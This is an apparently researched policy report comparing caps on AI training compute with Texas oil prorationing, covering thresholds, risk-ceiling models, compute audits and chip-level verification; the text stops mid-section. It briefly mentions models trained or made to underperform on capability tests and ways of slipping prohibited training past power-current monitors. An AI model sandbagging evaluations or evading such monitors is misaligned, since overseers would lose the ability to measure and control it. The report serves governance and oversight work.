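| At most 20 per cent growth a year, from 6.3 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^26 |

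The per-run limit is like a limit on one well, and starting another run is easier than drilling another well. The developer can complete 12 runs of the maximum size in the first year and 25 in the second, so its total training compute roughly doubles as its number of chips doubles.

A limit on chip-hours per period is the form of cap most similar to the oil allowable. With 69 million chip-hours a month, a developer could finish one run of 10^26 FLOP each month, or ten runs of 10^25. But if the developer could save unused hours for a year, it could use them all for one run of 1.2 × 10^27. A regulator worried about the largest models would also need a per-run limit, much as Texas used a gas limit alongside its market-demand ceiling.

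A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities R&D, such as the 15 per cent cap proposed by Larsen and Dean, allows more compute for that work as the developer grows. But it covers experiments, which the other rules might miss, as well as training runs.

The advantage of a growth limit is that nobody has to decide on the right absolute level. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, compute grows 64- to 125-fold in three years, while a rule that let it only double each year would allow eightfold growth. The weakness is that the rule accepts whatever developers used in the base year, which gives them a reason to use more in that year.

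### From a planned model to chip-hours

A developer can estimate the size of a run before it begins. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is

training compute = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which it trains. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

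A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens, needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 4 per cent below 10^26, the threshold in Californian law.

The regulator has to know how fast the chips work in practice to convert FLOP into chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 69 million chip-hours, or about 96 days on 30,000 chips.

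The word "useful" matters because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the same chips performed only 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would take about 93 million chip-hours and 129 days, but it would count the same under a limit in FLOP. Under a limit in chip-hours, a developer that raised its chips' speed from 3 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do a third more training within the same limit. A chip-hour limit would also loosen as chips improved, unless the regulator kept converting each chip's hours to those of one standard chip.

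FLOP and chip-hours each have a practical advantage as units for the limit. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, developers already estimate FLOP when they plan a run, and cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. The total also depends on which stages of training count under the rule.

### The thresholds in European and Californian law

Two laws already contain compute thresholds, but neither prohibits training a model above them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic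 risk if that model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that deploys such a model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly bill analysis puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in revenue and says that only large developers need a full safety framework.

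The model with 4 × 10^11 parameters would come under the European rules but narrowly miss the Californian ones. If its developer spent more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning, California's rules would apply too. Neither law would fine the developer for making the model ten times larger, but both would require reports, tests and precautions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the Californian approach as gathering evidence for future regulation "without freezing" the technology.

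State legislators have mostly avoided anything stronger. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. All nine frameworks it compared call for developers to write and publish a safety plan, assess risks and take measures to reduce them.

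Even a threshold that only triggers paperwork needs updating. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in comments to a Californian policy group that any threshold will become obsolete, so regulators should be able to update it easily.

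### Should compute decide which models may proceed?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues against using training compute to decide whether a developer needs more safeguards or has to pause. Regulators care about harm, but compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to the harm it could do. The paper recommends using compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny and early precautions such as better security. The decision to require more safeguards or a pause would then depend on the results of capability tests.

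A limit based on training compute can miss a dangerous model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program. Researchers reversed its goal to make it search for highly toxic molecules, and within six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, some of them known biochemical agents. Models of this kind can need far less compute than a frontier language model. Techniques applied after the main training run can also improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Conversely, a large model may turn out to be harmless.

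Capability tests also have weaknesses. A developer can run them only once the model exists, by which time the developer has spent most of the money. Testers may reach different conclusions, and proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than finding one. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a test. Compute is worse evidence of danger, but it is known earlier and is harder to dispute, which makes it a good filter.

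This is a strong argument against per-run bans such as the one MIRI proposes, which does allow exceptions, but it applies less directly to an aggregate cap. When Texas limited a well to 40 barrels a day, it had to show that the state as a whole was producing too much, not that the well's forty-first barrel was wasteful. A cap on total training compute could likewise slow the whole industry without requiring the regulator to judge any one model. But the regulator would still have to say how much training is too much, and could not work that out from compute figures alone.

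### What would replace the forecast of demand?

The Railroad Commission could start from the refiners' nominations and a federal forecast. If it allowed too much oil, inventories rose and put downward pressure on prices, and the commission could lower the limit in the next month's order.

A compute regulator would need an estimate of risk to choose a limit. Asking developers how much compute they planned to use would not help, because a limit equal to the total of their requests would restrain nobody.

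Under the AI Futures Project's proposal for a limit on risk, outside assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees, and the government would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. These estimates would replace the refiners' nominations used in oil prorationing.

A compute limit would be much harder to check than an oil forecast, whose error is measured in barrels and visible to everyone within weeks. The regulator could not tell from several years without a catastrophe whether its limit was right, too loose or unnecessarily tight. It also could not wait for a failure before correcting the limit, because the harm might be irreversible.

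Available estimates of the risk vary widely. The AI Futures Project's worked example assumes a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover if development runs at full speed. The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures cover different periods and events, so they do not strictly contradict one another, but a regulator who believed 75 per cent would choose a very different total from one who believed 5 per cent. Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates too unreliable to decide such questions on their own. They also warn that a risk limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

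### Could AI have a maximum efficient rate?

Texas also had a physical limit, the reservoir's maximum efficient rate, which did not depend on the market. The AI equivalent would be the fastest rate at which capabilities can grow without the danger exceeding an accepted level.

Gan's model contains a rate of this kind. It concerns the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control. Gan measures it as a hazard, meaning the rate per month at which the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

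hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of operating a model with the current capabilities for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. S stands for accumulated safety knowledge. Every increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. If c is the highest hazard the regulator will accept, the fastest safe pace is

pace = (c × e^S − h) ÷ k.

Safety research raises this limit, while more capable models usually lower it because both h and k rise with capability. With Gan's numbers, the safe pace at the beginning is about twenty times the pace the companies could manage, so the limit would not slow them. By the end, without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would by itself be 57 times too dangerous, so no pace would be safe, even zero.

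That last case has no equivalent in an oil field. A state can shut a well and leave the oil where it is, but a model already in use remains dangerous even after its developer stops training the next one. Slower development also exposes people to each model for longer. If safety research achieves nothing in that extra time, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody has measured h, k or the effect of safety research on S, whereas a petroleum engineer can measure the pressure of a reservoir. The safe rate is a useful way to set out the problem, but a regulator could not yet calculate it.

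### What a regulator could promise

Gan asks what follows if a regulator makes two promises without knowing how productive safety research will be. The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling, and also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead.

Most of the risk judgements in this scenario come from the AI Futures Project's example, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and good regulation cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. At the start, half of compute goes to capabilities research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause cuts the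 risk by the same amount as good regulation does in the example. At that productivity, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

The hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. Without safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model would be 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would follow after about 11 days on average. Safety research has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. This would take at least 17.2 months, even if the companies devoted all their compute to safety. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay.

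The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises under any rule unless safety research is at least 57 per cent (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as Gan assumes. The actual requirement is higher, because the companies also need some compute to build the next models.

Gan's best-performing plan first stops capabilities research for a year and gives all compute to safety research. By the end of that year the companies have four times as much compute, so they can repeat the original development path with an eighth of it instead of half. The rest still goes to safety research. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

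If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the opening phase would need to last only seven and a half months. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 per cent. Gan's calculations do not show whether any plan would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 per cent.

These results depend on whether safety knowledge lasts. If half of it stops being useful as models become more capable, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. A lower overall risk leaves the 57 and 69 per cent figures unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The ceiling also guarantees little by itself. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would give a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The 8 per cent figure depends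 on the hazard staying well below the ceiling for most of that time.

Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The more general result is that a compute limit fixes when capabilities arrive and leaves the risk to depend on how well safety research goes, while a risk ceiling fixes the risk and lets the dates move. In the scenario, a rule that leaves 7.7 per cent of compute for capabilities research always stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research turns out to be useless, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. A risk ceiling would instead delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

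A regulator with a compute allowable could therefore promise a delay with some confidence, but not a level of safety. It would make sense for it to monitor the pace of AI progress, which it can control. The AI Futures Project recommends measuring the capabilities of frontier models, including internal ones, and adjusting the compute shares in response. If capabilities grew faster than planned, the regulator could tighten the limit, as Texas did when oil stocks were high. Companies might make their models underperform on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

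There is also some disagreement about when the limit should be tightest. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a year-long pause that moves research compute to safety works best at the very beginning, because safety knowledge gained early protects against all later dangers. Starting then cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent. Waiting helps appreciably only if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge also fades. In that case the best start is a little over nine months in, and the gain over starting at once is about three percentage points. That is a small gain, given that the same scenario puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months.

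### Who should give up compute for safety research?

A limit on capabilities R&D frees compute but does not ensure that any of it goes to safety. A regulator that wants more safety research has to take the compute from either capabilities R&D or customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two using the same basic scenario. Customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months of full-speed development, or about two months of average service.

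If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers, safety's share can rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent while customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent. Capabilities still arrive on the original dates, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. Doing most of the safety work early lowers that chance to 51 per cent without taking more compute from customers.

Taking compute from capabilities R&D reduces the hazard by 25 per cent more per unit, because slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But halving research's share of compute would also delay the end of development by 4.1 months, or by 7.5 months if the companies' stock of chips stopped growing. That delay causes a large loss if customers could use the compute that research no longer needs once development is complete.

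The choice therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If they could use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the finish, up from 45 per cent before it, they are the better source. If they could use less, capabilities R&D should contribute too. At this budget the choice makes little difference to the risk. With flexible timing, the best plan that also cuts capabilities R&D lowers the risk by less than one percentage point more than the best plan that takes compute only from customers.

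Other assumptions can reverse the answer. If capabilities R&D already uses more than 64 per cent of compute, taking compute from it does less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's financial statements suggest that it may have passed that point. At least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, up from at least 62 per cent in 2025. Those figures include free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could still be below 64 per cent. Taking compute from research also becomes more attractive if customers may lose over 30 per cent of their services, or if each cut in service hurts them much more than the last.

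The level of risk matters less to this choice. If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the best customer-funded plan would reduce it to 14 per cent, and the 63.5 per cent dividing line would stay the same. A more serious problem is safety research that also makes models more capable. A regulator that fixed the shares without knowing whether safety research would have this effect could leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary.

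This scenario also uses an assumed hazard and an index of customer benefit instead of actual prices. It does not establish that 14.8 per cent is the right share for safety. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence, and a group of leading researchers wants safety and ethical use to receive one third or more of the money spent on AI R&D. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, sets no figure.

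Gan assumes in both models that companies obey the rules and the regulator can see how they use their chips. Anthropic says it manages its compute as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It estimated from best-effort labels for one week in 2026 that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute.

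## How would a regulator measure each developer's compute?

Texas checked its allowables by having people measure oil in tanks. Oil from the wells on a lease, the tract that an operator had the right to drill, flowed into storage tanks on the site. A pipeline company's gauger measured the oil's depth with a weighted steel tape before and after the company emptied a tank. A table for that tank converted the difference into barrels. The gauger also took the oil's temperature, because oil expands as it warms, and tested a sample for water and sediment. In a tank 15.5 feet across, an inch of oil is about 2.8 barrels, so misreading the tape by a quarter of an inch caused an error of only 0.7 barrels.

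The tanks mixed oil from several wells, but each well had its own allowable, so operators tested the wells one at a time and divided the lease's total in proportion to the results. Suppose three wells produce 50, 30 and 20 barrels in their 24-hour tests, and the tanks collect 2,400 barrels over the month. The operator then assigns them 1,200, 720 and 480 barrels.

Each month the operator reported its production, deliveries and remaining stock, and the pipeline company or trucker separately reported what it had collected. For any lease,

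stock at the start + production − stock at the end = deliveries,

and the operator's deliveries had to match the transporter's receipts. The two had different interests. The transporter did not want to pay for oil it had not received, and the operator wanted payment for every barrel. To hide production above the allowable, an operator usually needed a transporter willing to falsify its records too.

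### Who else could count the chip-hours?

An AI developer can produce the equivalent of the oil operator's report, because its software assigns jobs to chips and can log how long each job runs. The regulator then needs someone whose interests differ from the developer's to record the same chip-hours.

Cloud providers already measure the compute that developers rent, to bill them for it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme that would build on this. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would check the notification before granting access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible.

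A cloud provider knows which customer used how many chips and when, but usually not what the customer was computing. It may still recognise some patterns. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think providers could probably detect a job that a developer split up to avoid regulation.

Cloud records are less useful when the provider and the developer share a financial interest. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so no outside company bills it for the computing. Google and Amazon also supply chips to Anthropic, in which both have invested.

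A chip registry would cover owned chips as well as rented ones. It would list each chip's serial number, owner and location from the day it left the factory. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so the registry could start from very few sets of records. The regulator could also use the registry to calculate how much compute a developer could have used. A developer with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours every two weeks, and its logs should account for all of them.

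Outsiders can already make a rough estimate of this total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) how it estimates the compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. It relies partly on company disclosures, such as OpenAI's power capacity. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a developer with 1 gigawatt can run about 710,000 chips. A regulator could use such an estimate to catch a developer that reported only half its chips, but not to learn what the chips were doing.

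### From a job log to a published percentage

Larsen and Dean propose a way to turn a developer's logs into a verified compute allocation disclosure. The company would first build a database of every job it runs, recording the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry would also list the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents it started. For a job that runs a finished model, the entry would list the model and the amount of text. If the job serves customers or the company's own staff, the entry would also show whether the output is used for training. The company would keep a transcript unless it had promised a customer not to store any data.

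Larsen and Dean would next convert each developer's compute to a standard unit such as H100-hours, because a developer may use Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium at the same time. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that Epoch AI reports its estimates in the same way.

The conversion ratio can considerably change the measured share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for capabilities R&D and 100,000 newer chips to serve customers. Capabilities R&D takes 33 per cent of the company's compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, but 25 per cent if each counts as three, even though the company uses its chips in the same way. A company under a percentage cap would therefore want a high ratio for the chips that serve its customers.

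No single ratio for converting chips into H100s is right for every job. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that chip designs now differ in what limits their speed. Ordinary AI chips depend heavily on how fast they can read from separate memory, while some newer designs keep the data in memory on the chip. One of the newer chips might equal two H100s at training a model and four at generating text. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their ratios, which would at least let outsiders challenge the figures.

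AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities R&D and everything else. Capabilities R&D would include experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest two conditions for the definition. Limiting the listed activities should slow AI progress, even if companies relabel or adjust their work to avoid the limit, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job. Counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet both conditions, but it would leave no separate allowance for safety research or serving customers. They therefore allow exceptions, but would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds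 up progress. They would largely ignore jobs that use little compute. If narrow safety research or narrow product development proved too hard to judge, a regulator could drop those exceptions.

Idle chips get a category of their own, which covers spares, downtime and new racks that are not yet in use. With idle chips included, Larsen and Dean's example company looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
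|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer work that later feeds into training | 2% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Adding the customer work that feeds into training brings the capabilities share to 66 per cent.

Counting idle chips in the total lowers the percentage for each activity. The company's 64 per cent for capabilities R&D would be 69 per cent if the total covered only chips in use. A cap set as a percentage of all compute would also give a company a reason to keep obsolete chips, switched off, to make its total larger. A regulator could prevent this by applying the percentage to compute in use, but it would then need evidence, such as electricity readings, that the chips in use were working for customers or on safety.

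Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the breakdown every two weeks, along with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classified as something other than capabilities work, which it would choose at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute classified this way were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If a fiftieth were, the chance would be 45 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description.

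### How far could an auditor trust the figures?

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work into checking that the company used its visible compute as it reported and checking that it has no hidden compute. To check visible compute, an auditor could pick jobs from the log and examine their code, data and output. Looking for hidden compute requires an inventory of chips, which the auditor could compare with purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use.

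Suppose the inventory shows 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. The company has logged 31.0 million and counts 2.4 million as idle, which leaves 0.2 million unexplained. That is 0.6 per cent of the total, but at 400 trillion operations a second per chip it is enough for a run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be a useful experiment.

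Lifland thinks almost any limit short of switching off the chips needs both checks. Even a rule that delays the internal use of new models would fail if a company could run those models on chips that no auditor watched.

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic version would hold up in a real slowdown, when companies would have a lot to gain by cheating. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. They based this estimate on an analysis of possible attacks and countermeasures, not on trial audits of a real company. They worry especially about work done on outside compute and about mislabelled capabilities work, because both could happen without anyone explicitly lying. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or staff might hide work from the executives.

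To discourage this, Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties. Companies would start with the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and move as soon as possible to financial filings or reports with similar legal force.

Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities R&D at 15 per cent of a company's compute. The effect of a 6 per cent error depends on whether it is a percentage of all the company's compute or of the reported R&D figure. If it is 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might really be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than it was allowed. If it is 6 per cent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9 per cent.

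Even with the larger error, the example company would have to cut its capabilities R&D by about two thirds, from 64 to 21 per cent. Auditing of this quality could therefore enforce a large slowdown, but it could not reliably enforce small monthly changes like those Texas made.

### What has Anthropic published?

Anthropic released some figures on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could be important in a future slowdown.

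Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 per cent of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July. AI-driven R&D used about 12 per cent that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic discussed using such figures in a limit that might either reserve compute for safety or restrict the share available to AI research agents.

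A low share of compute does not necessarily mean little safety work. Anthropic notes that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. A week is also a short sample, since a company could report a high safety share during heavy testing and a low one during a large training run.

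These percentages break down only research compute. The share used to serve customers has to come from Anthropic's financial statements, which cover $8.9 billion of compute spending in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A regulator could not simply combine the two sources, because one measures six months of spending and the other measures a week of chip use. Chips also rent at different prices, so a dollar does not always buy the same number of chip-hours.

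Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measurements like these, which would make the next set of figures considerably more useful to a regulator.

### Which operations belong to a model?

A regulator that limits the compute used for one model also has to decide which work counts towards it. An invented example shows how much depends on this:

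| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final training run | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Run abandoned partway through | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Small experiments | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The final run and the fine-tuning add up to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26, but counting everything puts the model above it. Two companies that did identical work could therefore report different totals unless the rules specified what to include.

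If a training run fails and the developer resumes from a saved copy of the model, the operations up to that copy helped to produce the final weights and should count. If the developer starts again from nothing, the failed run did not contribute to the final weights, although the developer may have learned a lot from it. Excluding all abandoned runs would give companies a reason to describe useful experiments as failures. Safety tests, by contrast, should not count, because counting them would push a careful developer over the threshold sooner. A rule could exempt them as long as their results were not used in training.

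Synthetic data, which an AI model generates for training another model, can cost more than the training itself. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with the usual six for training. Suppose a model with 10^12 parameters writes 10^12 tokens, and a smaller model with 10^11 parameters trains on them once:

generating the data = 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

training the smaller model = 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

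A regulator that measured only the smaller model's training run would miss more than three quarters of this work. It would also miss the compute used to train the larger model.

The same problem arises with distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists three uses of compute to count: training the teacher, generating its outputs and training the student. Current policies typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

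Adding the teacher's full training compute to a student's total makes sense for judging whether the student might be dangerous, but under an aggregate cap it could count the same compute more than once. If ten students learned from one teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would count at least 10^27 FLOP, although the company trained the teacher only once. The regulator should instead count operations when they happen. Failed runs and data generation would then use up the allowable for that month or year, whatever model they contributed to. A teacher trained before the cap began would not use any of it.

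### Could the chips do the counting?

Counters built into the hardware would reduce the regulator's dependence on a company's own logs. Each counter would record only its own chip's operations, so the system would have to combine readings from thousands of chips and establish that they came from the same run.

*Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small processor to each AI chip to monitor its work and check it against agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would reveal any tampering or, in a stricter version, permanently disable the chip in response. The most robust design would give the processor direct access to the data passing through the chip. Petrie and Aarne work through an example of counting FLOP across many chips. The system could confirm that a developer had obeyed a limit without showing an auditor the model or its training data.

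Most of this proposed system does not yet exist. Petrie and Aarne want something ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimate that building it into new chips would take much longer. Manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

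Equipment added to existing chips would be faster to deploy but easier to tamper with. A device might plug into a spare slot in a server or replace the component that connects a chip to the network. Software on the chips could be even faster to deploy, but it would depend on the chips' existing security.

Electricity meters are a simpler option. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says tamper-detecting power meters could report how much energy chips use over time, but not reveal the internal details of a computation. The pattern of electricity use can still help show whether a company is running the job it declared.

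*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this idea by measuring the electric current that flows into a chip. A monitor compares the current with a recording of the declared work and raises an alarm if they do not match. In the tests, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training. But a company could get prohibited training past the monitor by recording that training and labelling it as customer service, so someone independent would have to make or check the recording.

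### Verification between countries that do not trust each other

A domestic regulator can send auditors into a company and prosecute it for lying to them. The United States and China could not rely on each other's auditors in the same way, and either might suspect that chips supplied by the other contained a hidden flaw.

Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that one country could use to check another's AI computing when trust between them is low. Devices on the network cables would copy the data moving between AI chips and produce a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes, and the other country would keep the data.

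Later, the inspectors would choose some of the hashes at random. The other country would have to put the matching data into a secure computer isolated from outside networks. This computer would repeat parts of the original work and check the results. Only an agreed answer, such as whether the job was training or customer service, would leave the computer. Guards, cameras and sensors would protect the site, because Cankaya does not expect tamper-proof hardware to be enough by itself.

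Random checks work well against a country that wants to keep its cheating secret. Suppose the inspectors check one job in 10,000, and the country runs 50,000 prohibited jobs that pass through the monitored cables. The chance that they select at least one of them is more than 99 per cent. Cheating stops being worthwhile once

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

A check might fail because of a software error or a faulty chip rather than cheating. If countries treated every failure as cheating, the agreement could quickly collapse, but if they dismissed too many as accidents, the checks would not deter anyone. Cankaya thinks countries would need to agree in advance how to investigate failures.

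Cankaya also doubts that a total FLOP count, or a breakdown of compute between training and serving customers, would be enough to prevent secret AI development. The proposed system would record evidence of every job so that inspectors could check other rules, such as a ban on using unapproved models. It could in principle be built from existing components, and the aim is to install it within weeks or months at less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Its security still needs extensive testing.

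The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree sharply about hardware verification between countries, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to complete impossibility. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose writer claims no special expertise, concludes that the tools are not ready to use yet. A treaty that paused training now would probably require countries to shut data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, though better verification would let countries reopen them.

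### The same computation for different purposes

A perfect FLOP counter in every chip would let a regulator enforce a limit on total compute, but enforcing a limit on capabilities R&D would also require knowing what each computation was for. An oil gauger didn't need to know what happened to the oil after it was measured. Texas did have to decide which wells were exempt, but it could often do so by testing how much a well produced.

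Identical AI computations can fall into different categories. Suppose a model solves a million maths problems overnight. If a customer paid for the answers, the work counts as serving customers. If researchers wanted to find out whether the model cheats, it may count as safety research. If the company trains its next model on the answers, it counts as capabilities R&D. The company might not decide to train on them until months later, after the auditor has approved the original classification.

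## How would permitted compute be divided among developers?

Texas never settled on one way to divide permitted oil production. The statewide schedules were based mostly on depth and acreage, but the Railroad Commission could use a separate formula for a particular field, which might count wells, acres, the volume of oil-bearing rock or a mixture of them. Owners had a reason to acquire more of whatever the formula counted. A compute regulator would deal with far fewer companies, but it should expect them to respond the same way.

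### Wells, acres and depth

The simplest method is to give every well the same amount. If ten owners have one well each and the field may produce 1,000 barrels a day, each owner gets 100. An owner who drills a second well gets two of eleven shares, or 182 barrels, although the land holds no more oil than before. The other nine lose about 9 barrels each, so they have a reason to drill second wells too. Once they all have, each owner is back at 100 barrels, and together they have wasted $570,000 on ten unneeded wells, at the Hendrick price of $57,000 each.

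Dividing by acreage removes this incentive, because an owner with a tenth of the land gets a tenth of the oil however many wells they drill. But oil does not lie evenly under a field. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979* describes a 1965 case about a formula that based half of each share on surface acreage and half on the volume of rock beneath it. The sand was thinner at the field's edge, and incoming water would have flooded the wells there before they could recover the oil beneath them. Counting acreage as well as volume helped those wells recover their oil sooner, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the formula.

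The statewide schedules, which the Commission called yardsticks, gave deeper wells larger allowables to help owners recover the higher cost of drilling them. In 1965 the Commission adopted a new yardstick for newly discovered fields but kept the 1947 one so that owners who had already drilled would not face new maximums.

### The Normanna decision

Several Texas fields used a compromise known as the one-third/two-thirds formula. The Commission divided a third of the field's output equally among the wells and the rest by acreage:

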